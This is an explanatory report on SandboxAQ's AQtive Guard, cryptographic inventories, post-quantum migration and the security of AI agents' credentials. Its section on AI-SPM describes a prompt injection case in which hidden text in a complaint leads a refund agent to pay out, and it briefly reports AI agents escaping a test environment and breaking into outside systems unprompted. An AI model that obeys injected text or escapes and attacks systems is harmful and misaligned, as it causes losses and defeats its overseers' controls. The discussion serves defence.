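# Jack Hidary on AI, encryption and cybersecurity: the case behind SandboxAQ's AQtive Guard

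## Jack Hidary, SandboxAQ and the encryption that organizations rely on

Jack Hidary is the chief executive of SandboxAQ, a company in Palo Alto, California. It sells AQtive Guard, software that finds the encryption, keys and machine credentials in a large organization and ranks what to fix. Hidary says an organization must first learn what cryptography it runs. He calls AI the "here and now threat" in cybersecurity, partly because companies are giving logins to AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions in other software. A hacker who steals such a login can do whatever the agent could. Hidary also wants organizations to start replacing their encryption before quantum computers can break it. "This has to happen now," he said in an early 2026 interview with theCUBE, a technology video channel.

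He has worked on both technologies for years. According to the World Economic Forum's biography, *Jack Hidary*, he led AI and quantum teams at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and wrote the textbook *Quantum Computing: An Applied Approach*. His group started inside Alphabet in 2016. Alphabet spun it off in March 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *SandboxAQ launches new service to tackle shadow AI security risks* (2025), though Hidary puts the date at mid-2022. SandboxAQ had raised $950 million by the end of 2025 from investors including Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia.

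Hidary sells the remedy he recommends. SandboxAQ gains a customer when a bank decides that it doesn't know its own cryptography, and it stands to gain many when a government orders everyone to migrate. On theCUBE, Hidary asked for "more push from the government". This doesn't make him wrong, but his word alone isn't enough to establish how urgent the problem is.

### What happens when a banking app connects

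When a customer logs in to a bank's app on a phone, the app has to send a password across networks where strangers can listen. The phone and the bank's server first need to agree on a secret that no listener can work out. They do this in a fraction of a second, in an exchange called a TLS handshake, after Transport Layer Security, the protocol that sets its rules.

The app first sends the server a list of the algorithms it supports. These are published methods for scrambling data, signing it or agreeing on a secret. They can be public because the security depends on the key, a long number that each method uses. The server picks from the list and sends back its certificate, a small file that links the bank's web address to a public key. The certificate includes an expiry date and the digital signature of a certificate authority, an organization that the phone's software trusts to confirm such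 links. The server also signs the exchange with its private key, the secret counterpart of the public key in the certificate. If both signatures are valid, the machine at the other end holds the bank's private key and is not an impostor's. The two sides also exchange temporary public values, which they use to compute the same session key. A fast algorithm such as AES then uses that key to encrypt everything they send, including the password.

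Each piece can fail on its own. An expired certificate can stop the app from connecting, a stolen private key lets a thief pose as the bank, and an attacker may be able to break an outdated algorithm without stealing a key. These are all cryptographic assets, which are anything an organization's encryption depends on, such as a key, a certificate, an algorithm or a software library. A cryptographic inventory is a maintained list of those assets that records where they are and what they protect.

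Hidary tends to simplify this. In Inside Quantum Technology's *Sandbox AQ CEO Jack Hidary on the migration to quantum-secure encryption*, a 2022 interview, he described everything in a mobile banking app as "RSA encrypted". In practice, the handshake uses RSA or an elliptic-curve method, and AES or a similar cipher encrypts the traffic. The weakness he had in mind is still real, because an attacker who can break the key agreement gets the session key and can read the traffic.

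### RSA, elliptic curves and Shor's algorithm

The handshake relies on public-key cryptography, in which each party publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. This is safe only while nobody can compute the private key from the public one. Each method therefore uses a calculation that is easy to do but impractically slow to reverse.

In RSA, which dates from the late 1970s, a key's owner picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with an exponent e. The private exponent d is chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To encrypt a message, the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. The owner recovers the message by raising the result to the power d and again keeping the remainder. For example, p = 5 and q = 11 give n = 55, and choosing e = 3 gives d = 27. The message 2 is encrypted as 2³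 = 8, and 8²⁷ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 55. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 × 11 can find d as easily as the owner did. A common real-world n has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, and no publicly known method lets ordinary computers factor a properly made one in a practical amount of time.

Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces the primes with a rule for adding points on a curve of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where the coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Both sides know a starting point G. The key's owner adds G to itself k times, publishes the resulting point Q and keeps k secret. Repeated doubling computes Q from k in a few hundred steps even when k has 77 digits, but nobody knows a fast way to recover k from Q on ordinary hardware. A 256-bit curve key is roughly as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key.

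In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found that both problems contain a repeating pattern, and that a quantum computer could find the length of the repeat quickly. The 55 from above shows how this breaks RSA. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainders on division by 55: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 9, 18 and so on. The sequence reaches 1 at the 20th power and then starts over. Halve the 20, and 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 34. One less than 34 is 33, which shares the factor 11 with 55. One more is 35, which shares the factor 5. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.)

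For a 617-digit n, the repeat is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer would put a huge number of exponents into superposition, a combined state of many values, and compute the remainders for all of them together. A measurement returns only one result, so Shor's algorithm first applies a Fourier transform, which makes the contributions from wrong repeat lengths mostly cancel while those from the right one add up. Ordinary arithmetic can then usually recover the length from the measured number. With elliptic curves, the same method finds a repeat in two variables. The point aG + bQ stays the same if a increases by k and b decreases by 1, so finding the repeat reveals the secret k.

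Breaking key agreement and signatures with Shor's algorithm would take a quantum computer with far more error-corrected capacity than any known machine has. Hidary uses the term "Q-Day" for the day such a computer arrives. Shor's algorithm doesn't work against AES, so the urgent task is to replace key agreement and signatures.

### The replacement standards

Post-quantum cryptography, or PQC, means encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST (2024), the US standards body, released its first three final PQC standards on 13 August 2024. FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a key. FIPS 204 specifies the signature method ML-DSA, and FIPS 205 specifies a second signature method, derived from a design called SPHINCS+. A fourth standard, FIPS 206, was still in development in June 2026, when NIST last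 updated its project page, *PQC Standardization Process* (2017).

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on lattice problems. Roughly, the key's owner has a secret list of small numbers and publishes linear equations that the list satisfies, with a little random error added to each answer. School algebra would recover the list if there were no errors, but with them no known method, quantum or ordinary, can recover it in a practical amount of time at the sizes in use. The design behind FIPS 205 relies instead on hash functions, which reduce data to short fingerprints. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which is built on error-correcting codes, as a backup to ML-KEM. SandboxAQ has a link to HQC, and Biometric Update's headline described the choice as approval of a SandboxAQ algorithm.

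NIST has since begun retiring the old methods. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out which existing standards are vulnerable and what replaces them. NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's summary in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). NIST still allows deprecated methods but warns that continuing to use them carries risk.

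In his 2022 interview, Hidary was right about the overall direction but less accurate on the details. He expected "stamped specs" from NIST within two or three weeks. NIST selected four algorithms that summer but took two more years to finish the standards. He also said the migration would mean updating software on about 20 billion devices, with no new hardware. The US National Security Agency is less optimistic. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency told operators in a December 2026 advisory to triage equipment they cannot patch.

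### What Hidary means by a large quantitative model

SandboxAQ says AQtive Guard's analysis relies on large quantitative models, or LQMs, its own name for AI models that learn from numerical data and equations. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text. Hidary's examples of LQMs come mostly from chemistry. On theCUBE, he said the company pays laboratories to run thousands of robotic experiments, then trains its models on the measurements and on synthetic data based on the laws of physics and chemistry. One related tool predicts the structure of a protein and how tightly a candidate drug will bind to it.

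The Q in SandboxAQ stands for both quantum and quantitative. The company's models use the equations of quantum physics because molecules follow them, but the models run on GPUs, the same kind of chip that runs language models. Hidary said quantum computers are "not ready yet".

Hidary said language models were suited to marketing, customer service and law, but that anyone who wants a new battery or a risk model needs something trained on numbers. By the end of 2026, that division looks too simple. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes how the AI company Anthropic used unreleased versions of Claude, its language model, to produce a quantum algorithm that attacks the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is faster only in theory and threatens no system in use, but producing it is very different work from customer service.

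It is also unclear how informative the label is in cybersecurity. Molecules obey known equations, unlike a company's collection of certificates. SandboxAQ's press release for AQtive Guard, *More than 1 Billion AI Agents Spawn a Vast New Cyber Attack* (2025), describes a "Cyber LQM" that filters and clusters information about an organization's cryptographic assets to rank the problems, but it doesn't describe the training data or any equations. Conventional statistical software can also filter and cluster, so the name alone is not evidence of an advantage.

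### From quantum computers to AI agents

AQtive Guard began as a tool for finding old encryption that quantum computers could break. In 2022 Hidary described machine-learning tools that crawl a network and map where it uses RSA or elliptic curves, a job that would take a telecom company six to nine months. An early version was called AQ Analyzer, and Inside Quantum Technology's *Quantum Tech Pod Episode 41* links it to "store now, decrypt later" attacks, in which thieves keep encrypted data until they can read it.

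In April 2023 SandboxAQ combined the tools in a Security Suite, sold by annual subscription. HPCwire reported that the suite had one module for continuous inventory and another for fixing the weaknesses found, though only select customers could preview the second. In his launch statement, Hidary said that many large companies have old systems "riddled with old protocols such as MD5 and SHA-1". Both are hash functions with known breaks, and an attacker who can make a false file with the same hash as a genuine one may be able to pass it off as the original. This may be his best argument for an inventory, because it holds even if nobody ever builds a useful quantum computer.

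AQtive Guard replaced the suite in March 2024. Quantum Zeitgeist's *SandboxAQ’s AQtive Guard* presents it as protection against "AI-driven and Quantum attacks", with AI now listed first, and names the US Air Force, Vodafone and SoftBank Mobile among the organizations SandboxAQ had helped over the previous year. SandboxAQ announced the product's general availability twice, first in the news covered by Quantum Computing Report's *SandboxAQ Announces General Availability of Its AQtive Guard Platform* (2024) and again on 22 April 2025. The second launch was most likely for a version that SandboxAQ runs in the cloud, though the company didn't spell this out. It also invited customers to secure "priority access" for early deployment, even though general availability normally means that any customer can buy the finished product.

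The 2025 relaunch focused on AI agents. SandboxAQ wrote its headline as if a billion of them were already in use, but a few paragraphs later Hidary predicted that number "in the next few years". The software would now track non-human identities (NHIs), the accounts and credentials that programs and AI agents use to log in to other systems. SandboxAQ did not mention the quantum threat in the release, and the closest reference was to the move to NIST's new standards.

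The technical case for the extension was that agents often log in with keys and certificates, which a scanner for cryptographic assets already looks for. The next additions had less to do with encryption. In December 2025 SandboxAQ introduced AI security posture management (AI-SPM), which finds the AI systems in an organization, assesses their risks and enforces rules on their use. In March SandboxAQ (2026) added cloud scanning for hidden AI models and agents, guardrails that check what goes into and comes out of AI applications, and risk analysis of MCP servers, the connectors through which AI models reach outside tools and data. Screening a chatbot's prompts requires different skills from finding old RSA keys, so experience in one is little evidence of skill in the other. SandboxAQ opened AI-SPM to only a limited set of customers in December, and the March additions went to "select customers",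 with broader availability due later in 2026.

The company continued its older cryptography business alongside AI security. A week after the AI-SPM launch, SandboxAQ (2025) announced a five-year agreement to find and list cryptographic assets for the US defense department's chief information officer, as a first step towards PQC. By May 2026, the company was describing AQtive Guard in its *Newsroom* as one platform for "two problems, cryptographic posture management and AI security".

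SandboxAQ's main corporate news of 2026 was unrelated to its security software. In June the US Department of Commerce awarded the company $500 million to develop new materials for chip factories. Stan (2026) reports in *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials* that the department gets a minority stake without voting rights in return, plus royalties if the work succeeds. The same department includes NIST, which writes the post-quantum standards, and now has a financial interest in a company that sells help in adopting them.

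## Finding and fixing weak cryptography with AQtive Guard

An inventory comes first because nobody can replace a key they don't know about. A large bank probably has many such keys. Its developers call encryption functions in code they wrote years ago, and its servers and laptops hold certificates and key files. Cloud providers manage more keys on its behalf, and suppliers ship products with cryptography sealed inside. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2023) write in *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a draft NIST guide, that system owners often don't know which components contain cryptography or how those components use it.

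In *Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability*, Zelenovic, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2026) study "Organisation A", a large European company that handles post, payments and digital identity. Developers, infrastructure staff, cloud teams and vendors each controlled part of its encryption, and nobody was responsible for all of it. The team had good evidence of what modern systems were running, but sometimes had only partial or indirect evidence for older ones.

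An inventory also saves time in an emergency. If researchers break an algorithm tomorrow, a company with a current list can look up where it uses that algorithm instead of having to search for it. Andrew McLaughlin, SandboxAQ's chief operating officer, told S&P Global (2026) that cryptography is like the locks in a house. In his analogy, the owner needs to know where the locks are and what they protect, because ordinary burglars try 12345 and a new kind of burglar has a quantum key that opens anything.

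In *From Noise to Clarity*, a SandboxAQ conference presentation, Howe (2025) cites official US and Australian plans that start with a complete inventory, and an EU roadmap that calls an inventory a "no-regret" move. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026), a review with no obvious stake in the product, also treats discovery as the prerequisite for every other decision in the transition.

### From scan to repair

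AQtive Guard's Discover module builds the inventory, and its Protect module handles the repair of the weaknesses found. Discover can draw on security products the customer already runs, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which sits on laptops and servers, and Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, which log network traffic. AQtive Guard also works with Amazon's and Google's clouds. The sources complement one another. Software on a server can find a key file that nobody has used for months, which wouldn't appear in a firewall log, while the firewall may reveal an old device that can't run CrowdStrike's software.

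Much of this work needs no AI. The list of algorithms that a phone sends at the start of a TLS handshake is normally unencrypted, so a scanner can read it. A certificate includes its algorithm, key length and expiry date. Source code is harder to check. In *Cryptoscope*, an IBM paper, Moffie, Boehm and colleagues (2025) explain that a plain search for encryption functions may find the algorithm but not the key size, or whether the program is encrypting or decrypting. Their tool uses conventional program analysis, tracing backwards from the instruction that performs the operation to find where each setting came from. Hidary didn't explain in 2022 which part of the job needed SandboxAQ's machine-learning tools.

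The next step is to merge everything into one inventory, which is fiddly. Newhouse and colleagues point out that one tool may list a server by name alone while another adds its network port number. Unless software reconciles the two entries, the same server can appear twice. To avoid this, the NIST project experimented with a shared file format called the cryptographic bill of materials.

SandboxAQ then ranks the findings with its "Cyber LQM", which it says can also trace them to root causes. Suppose 400 servers have the same outdated encryption library because staff copied them all from one template. A single warning that points to the template would be much more useful than 400 separate ones, but an ordinary database query could group the servers by library version. A trained model would be more valuable if it could work out, say, that an unlabelled server handles payments. SandboxAQ hasn't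 said whether its model can do that.

At least some of the analysis is rule-based, since SandboxAQ also advertises a query engine with ready-made rule sets for compliance standards. A rule such as "flag every RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits" is easy to write and check. The company says its analysis reduces false positives (warnings about things that aren't problems), but it gives no figures. It also doesn't appear to have published a comparison between the Cyber LQM and a simple rule-based ranking, which would be the obvious way to show what the AI adds.

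SandboxAQ says AQtive Guard's generative assistant helps staff navigate standards and regulations. The platform separately recommends fixes, and Protect can carry out some of them by renewing a certificate, revoking a key or "rotating" it (replacing it with a new one).

### How the repair order changes with the threat

Imagine that a scan of a bank turns up three problems: an expired certificate on a test server, a 1,024-bit RSA key on a payment gateway, and 2,048-bit RSA protecting customer records that must stay secret for 20 years. SandboxAQ hasn't published the formula that would rank them, but Zelenovic and colleagues have published one:

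Priority = 0.4 × importance + 0.4 × exposure + 0.2 × uncertainty

Importance runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Exposure is 3 if the time the data must stay secret plus the migration time exceeds the time until a quantum computer can break the encryption. It is 2 in borderline cases and 1 otherwise. Uncertainty runs from 0 to 2 and is higher when the evidence is poor. Organisation A assumed it had eight years.

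If the evidence for all three findings is good, uncertainty is 0. The records must stay secret for 20 years and would take perhaps three years to migrate, which makes 23 years, well over eight. They score 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4, which puts them in the most urgent group. If the payment data must stay secret for only two years and the new key takes a year to install, the gateway scores 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, which is "not urgent" in Organisation A's scheme.

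This is a strange verdict on a 1,024-bit key, which a well-equipped attacker could plausibly break without any quantum computer. The formula misses the problem because its exposure term covers only the quantum threat. If exposure instead means "could an attacker exploit this now?", the order of the two serious findings flips:

| Finding | Importance | Score against a future quantum computer | Score against an attacker today |
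|---|---|---|---|
| Expired certificate on a test server | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,024-bit RSA key on a payment gateway | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2,048-bit RSA protecting 20-year records | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The expired certificate ranks last both times. But it is the only one of the three that may already be stopping something from working, so a team that cares most about outages would renew it first, which might take ten minutes. A sensible bank would probably renew the certificate, then replace the gateway key, and start planning for the records in the same week because that job is the longest.

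The result also depends on numbers that no scanner can supply. Organisation A decided that its own payment gateway needed ten years of secrecy, not two, and with that figure the invented gateway would score 2.4 on the quantum measure as well. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in its *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024) that automated tools could collect at most three of the nine items that federal agencies must report about each cryptographic system. Staff had to enter the rest by hand, including how long the data needs protection. An AI model can't rank the 20-year records correctly unless someone tells it how long they need protection or it can infer this from other information.

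People also overrule the formula. Organisation A put the devices in its sorting centres in the second wave of repairs, even though they score 2.8, the maximum. Its review boards were supposed to adjust for practical constraints such as suppliers' readiness, and the manufacturer controls the cryptography in those devices.

### Faster discovery and automatic repair

SandboxAQ's claims about speed have changed a lot. In the 2022 Inside Quantum Technology interview, Hidary estimated that discovery would take six to nine months. In April 2025, the company promised "value from the first hour of use" for customers who connect CrowdStrike.

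The two claims are compatible. Hidary was describing a whole discovery process, while the 2025 promise covers the first useful findings from data CrowdStrike has already collected. An hour seems plausible for that. How long a reasonably complete inventory takes now is unclear, but Organisation A's experience suggests that scanning speed isn't the main constraint. Its staff had to find out who owned each system, question suppliers and fit scans into limited maintenance windows, because broad scanning can disrupt live services.

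The claims about repair are harder to reconcile. In the 2025 release, SandboxAQ said the product "streamlines and automates the entire lifecycle" of keys and identities, including rotation and revocation. Ten months later, McLaughlin told S&P Global, "Looking ahead, we can do automated remediation", and gave the example of upgrading a certificate to NIST's post-quantum standards.

On a charitable reading, he meant only such upgrades. Replacing an RSA key with a new RSA key leaves the rest of the system alone, whereas moving to ML-DSA requires every connected program to support a new kind of signature. Automatic key rotation is useful, but a product could easily offer it without yet being able to automate a post-quantum migration. Still, McLaughlin described automated remediation in general as a future capability, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration of each type of repair.

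### How much the tools miss

A discovery tool can fail by missing weak cryptography or by raising false alarms. SandboxAQ doesn't appear to have published a rate for either.

The Newhouse draft comes closest to an official test. NIST brought together tools from SandboxAQ, IBM, Microsoft, Cisco and others in its laboratory. The main test plan has eight scenarios. In one, the testers replay recorded TLS traffic past the tool. In another, they place key files on a Windows machine and check whether the scanner detects them. In two others, they scan ordinary installed software and note what the tool reports, but they have no list of what it should find, so they can't tell what it missed. For all eight, the draft lists only the expected results, with no count of what each tool found or missed. Marc Manzano, who runs SandboxAQ's cybersecurity business, is a co-author, as are staff from several other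 vendors. NIST states that naming a product doesn't imply endorsement.

NIST has not replaced the December 2023 draft with a final version. On its project page, *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, it still calls the volumes preliminary drafts and says updates will come out as separate papers. One of these (NIST, 2025) maps the tools' functions to standard lists of security controls rather than measuring the tools' accuracy. In March 2026, the security company QuSecure was still describing NIST laboratory tests for "capability gaps" as future work.

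Customers want these results. *The second draft of NIST cybersecurity white paper 39* (Chen, 2025) told a mailing list about a NIST paper on crypto-agility, the ability to swap one cryptographic algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. Within ten minutes, a subscriber replied that they had been looking forward to results for inventory tools. Another doubted that NIST would list tools in such a document and pointed to the same laboratory project.

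SandboxAQ's customer cases show that the product finds real problems. According to SandboxAQ (2024), the Japanese telecom company SoftBank used AQtive Guard to monitor a local government's network. The software found several servers using discouraged encryption or none at all, and several certificates that needed updating, which SoftBank's team then fixed. But this was one network, and no one reported an independent check for weaknesses the software had missed. SoftBank (2025) reports measurements from the company's own work with SandboxAQ, but on a different subject, how combining old and new encryption affects communication speed.

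The Pentagon is a more impressive customer. SandboxAQ first completed a prototype project with the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, and called its demonstration there successful without giving results. The five-year agreement with the department's chief information officer followed in December 2025. The Pentagon chose the product after a trial, which is some evidence in its favor, and could probably examine it more closely than most customers could. But adoption doesn't show how much of a network's weak cryptography the product finds. The company's descriptions of the deal also differ. The press release covers discovery and inventory, while McLaughlin said the deal also included automated remediation.

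*Cryptographic Asset Discovery and Inventory for Embedded Systems* (2026) argues that commercial tools serve office computing and neglect embedded systems, the computers built into equipment, even though these systems dominate defence platforms. A tool could therefore inventory the Pentagon's office servers well and still miss many of the systems that matter in a war.

Actual miss rates have to come from research on other tools. In *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them*, Näther and Hirsch (2026) built a scanner called Crypsy and tested it on files containing 197 known uses of cryptography. It found 130 and missed 67, or 34%. However, 43 of the misses came from differences in counting, for example when the scanner listed an encryption object once and the answer key listed every use of it. Without those cases, the miss rate falls to 16%. Counted by component instead of by individual use, it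 falls to 4%. A vendor that quotes a miss rate should therefore also explain what it counted.

Näther and Hirsch also ran CBOMkit, an open-source tool, on the part of the test written in the programming language Go. CBOMkit found 38 of 70 uses, while Crypsy found 62. The comparison is a little unfair to CBOMkit, since the researchers designed both Crypsy and the test, and some of the 70 uses were outside CBOMkit's stated coverage. But CBOMkit still missed about a third of the uses within that coverage.

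False alarms may be the bigger problem. On ten real services, Crypsy scanned 57,610 files in under six minutes and found 370 components. All 370 were genuine, and the scanner flagged 91 of them as weak. After checking the warnings by hand, Näther and Hirsch estimated that only about 30% called for action. The scanner flags an old hash function whether a program uses it to protect a password or to label a temporary file. A similar test could show whether the Cyber LQM can reliably tell those cases apart, which would save security teams a lot of work.

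IBM's results for Cryptoscope look better. Moffie and colleagues report that the tool captured the full operation, along with its keys and other components, in more than 92% of test cases. But they were testing their own tool, and it didn't yet cover certificates or network protocols. Neither study included AQtive Guard, so its accuracy could be higher or lower than these figures.

### Whether repairs should wait for the inventory

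The security consultancy NVISO thinks that the usual advice gets the order wrong. NVISO's *The Road to Post-Quantum Readiness Part 2 of 2* recommends starting with risk. A company should pick out its long-lived secrets, its internet-facing systems and the keys on which everything else relies, take an inventory of those, and begin repairs while the wider search continues. Otherwise it may spend years on a catalogue while its most sensitive data remains exposed. NVISO lists SandboxAQ among the vendors whose tools can speed up the search, but warns that automated discovery often misses custom protocols, old systems and cryptography in unexpected places. (NVISO sells advice, so its preference for expert judgment over software isn't disinterested either.)

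The reply is that a company can't rank risks it hasn't found. Everyone at the bank knows the payment gateway matters, but they may not know that it still uses a 1,024-bit key. NVISO concedes much of this when it says most organizations have more cryptographic dependencies than anyone can name from memory.

In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Organisation A called its approach discovery-first, but it scanned payments, customer identity and its certificate system first. SandboxAQ says AQtive Guard can fix weaknesses "as they are identified", so its product doesn't require a finished inventory either. NVISO is right that repairs shouldn't have to wait for a complete list. Hidary's advice holds up if "first" means a quick look at the most important systems, but it is much weaker if it means a year of cataloguing.

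Quick repairs can also cause failures. Some apps accept only one certificate, so they may refuse to connect if software renews it automatically. Changing the algorithm is even riskier. Newhouse and colleagues warn that an organization generally can't replace an algorithm until every component of the system is ready for the new one, and that post-quantum signatures and keys can be too large for some existing protocols.

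Hurried patching can cause faults. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, the Associated Press (November 2026) reported on a week of failures at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. However, organizations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage. Those patches fixed software and did not change keys, so the parallel is only rough.

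Relying only on people isn't safe either, because they forget to renew certificates. The bank in the example could let software renew the certificate on its test server, where a mistake would do little harm. For the payment gateway, it would want an engineer to try the new key on a copy of the system first, check that its payment partners can still connect, and keep a way to switch back.

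## AI agents as targets and tools of attackers

Suppose the bank also sets up an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the payment and returns the money, so it needs its own login to the payment system. In *Non-human identities*, an October article for the World Economic Forum, Hidary (2025) argued that companies are handing out such logins faster than their security teams can track them. He said agents often get "broad, persistent access" without the safeguards companies apply to people. Many companies have adopted "zero trust", in which systems keep checking who is asking and grant as little access as possible, but he said most apply it only to humans. As with encryption, he wants companies to start by finding out what they have.

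A few months later, in the interview where he called AI the "here and now threat", Hidary told theCUBE that hackers who get hold of an agent's login "can have the run of the show".

Hidary's warnings cover several dangers that need different defenses. A thief can steal an agent's login, an attacker can use AI to break in faster, and employees can paste secrets into a chatbot without any attacker involved. AQtive Guard is most useful against stolen logins.

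### What a thief can do with an agent's login

Agents often log in with an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove it is allowed to use a service. An attacker who steals the key can log in without malware. Hidary describes a "kill chain" of weaknesses: accounts with too many permissions, credentials written into code, and neglected certificates.

At the bank, a developer in a hurry might write the agent's key into its source code. If a contractor copied the code to a laptop, a thief who broke into the laptop could use the key to send the payment system a refund request. The system would check the key, find it valid and pay. Hidary calls authentication alone "a false sense of security" because that check doesn't show who is using the key.

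The size of the loss depends on what the bank lets the key do. If it allows refunds of up to $5,000 to any account, and the system accepts one request per second, the thief could take $18 million in an hour. If the bank had instead limited the agent to 200 refunds a day of at most $100 each, payable only to the card that made the original purchase, the thief could send out at most $20,000 a day, and it would go to the bank's own customers. The agent could probably handle ordinary complaints just as well under those limits.

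Rotation helps at an earlier step. If software replaces the key every night, a key from a month-old copy of the code is useless. But rotation doesn't stop a thief who uses the key within minutes or who has broken into the place where the bank stores its new keys.

Before the theft, an inventory could show the bank that the key sits in source code and gives access to the whole payment system. Afterwards, it would help staff find the right key to revoke. It doesn't block any step by itself.

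So "the run of the show" is accurate only for agents with too much access. Hidary thinks such access is common, but his article has no figures on this.

Stolen access was a major problem before companies had many agents. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* reports that attacks on identities made up 60% of the incidents Cisco's response team handled in 2024. Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, predicted to Axios that agents would become the "No. 1 attack vector" because companies have given them "the crown jewels to everything". Gerry's company sells security services, but a recent case is consistent with his forecast. In April 2026 the cloud platform Vercel disclosed that hackers had entered its internal systems through Context.ai, an outside tool that one of its employees used, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The hackers claimed to have stolen the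 credentials of Vercel's customers and put the data up for sale, so the break-in could lead to others.

The Vercel breach supports Hidary's broader point that a tool with access to a company's systems can become a way in for attackers, whether or not the tool is an AI agent. It is weaker evidence for his remedy. Tighter limits on what the tool could access might have reduced the damage, but a list of Vercel's own keys and agents wouldn't have stopped a break-in at another company.

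### What AI-SPM covers and what it can't stop

SandboxAQ's main product for addressing these risks is AI-SPM. In its launch announcement, SandboxAQ (2025) said the product searches a company's code and cloud systems for models, agents and the MCP servers that connect them to other tools. It checks each one for weaknesses such as insecure software components, data leaks and unauthorized access, and watches for unusual behavior.

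At the bank, this could find a refund agent that one team set up without telling the security department, and flag that its key gives it too much access. The search has to be continuous because a company can acquire agents without installing anything. Gerry pointed out that vendors are switching on AI inside products their customers approved long ago.

AI-SPM is much less useful against an agent that misuses valid permissions. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a customer's complaint might contain a line of hidden text saying that the bank has already approved refunds for all of the customer's purchases. The agent may treat the text as an instruction and pay. Nobody has stolen a key, the agent is on the approved list, and every refund is within the agent's limits, so a scan of its settings could find nothing wrong.

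SandboxAQ's guardrails might catch the hidden line, but an attacker can keep rewording it until a version gets through. Monitoring might notice 50 sudden refunds but would probably miss two. Panelists at Davos in January 2026 still considered prompt injection a significant challenge, according to SC Media's *New cybersecurity challenges posed by AI agents discussed at Davos 2026* (2026).

The bank could require an employee to approve any refund above $50, which would be more dependable but would sacrifice some of the speed it wanted from the agent. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said more generally in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that companies can limit agents' permissions and monitor what they do, but lose some "capability and speed" by doing so.

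Hidary also worries about agents that go wrong without credential theft, but two of his three examples are poor. He cites the Morris worm of 1988 and Stuxnet, the malware built to attack Iranian centrifuges, as evidence that autonomous agents develop capabilities their creators didn't expect. Both programs copied themselves as designed and spread further than intended, but neither learned anything. His other example, a ChatGPT model that got out of its test environment in 2024, is a better one. In 2026, as Johnson reports, agents from several AI developers broke into outside systems with no human attacker directing them, and credential theft doesn't explain those cases.

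### Secrets in chatbots

At Davos in January 2026, Hidary told the newspaper The National that Samsung engineers had put confidential company information into ChatGPT. In SandboxAQ's (2026) retelling, the model could then reveal that information to other people. He said he was worried about "generic chatbots", not "closed, licensed AI tools".

As soon as an engineer presses enter, the text leaks to another company's servers, where Samsung no longer controls it. A further leak to a stranger through the chatbot is possible, but the provider would have to train a model on the conversation, the model would have to memorize the passage, and the stranger would have to enter a prompt that brings it up. Hidary offered no evidence that anyone had extracted Samsung's information this way. His distinction between types of chatbot is still sensible, because a business contract can forbid the provider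 from training on what employees type.

Other security leaders share the concern. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading worry about generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The share most worried about attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47% to 29%.

Some companies may be making the problem worse. SandboxAQ's Marc Manzano said in Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn't*, without giving a number, that some large organizations were weakening their data security policies so that AI systems could use more information.

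### A billion agents

In SandboxAQ's April 2025 release, Hidary predicted that over a billion AI agents with "significant autonomous power" would exist within a few years. He gave no source and didn't define "agent".

OODA Loop's *Trust in the age of agentic AI systems* includes a forecast of more than 45 billion "non-human and agentic identities" by the end of 2025, over 12 times the number of people in the global workforce. That comparison implies a workforce of a little under 4 billion, so a billion AI agents would be roughly one for every four workers. The 45 billion covers much more than AI agents, since ordinary programs have accounts too.

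That seems plausible if every office program comes with an assistant that can send an email and those assistants count, but the forecast is much bolder if "significant autonomous power" means control over money or machinery. The total also depends on how one counts copies. If a company starts 10,000 copies of an agent for an hour's work and then shuts them all down, it isn't obvious whether to count 10,000 agents or one.

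Hidary was right that the use of agents was growing. In SandboxAQ's survey that same month, 75% of organizations planned to adopt agents within three years, and by September 2026 Gerry was describing them as a routine part of business software. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count to check his figure of a billion against, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure, since a single agent with an unrestricted key to the payment system is enough to put the bank at risk.

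### The companies without "an AI plan"

Hidary told theCUBE that 75% to 80% of big companies use generative AI and that "only 6%" of those have an AI plan, meaning a plan and framework for keeping it secure. He didn't name a source, but the numbers closely match his own company's survey (SandboxAQ, 2025), which reported that 79% of organizations were running AI in production and 6% had a "comprehensive, AI-native security strategy".

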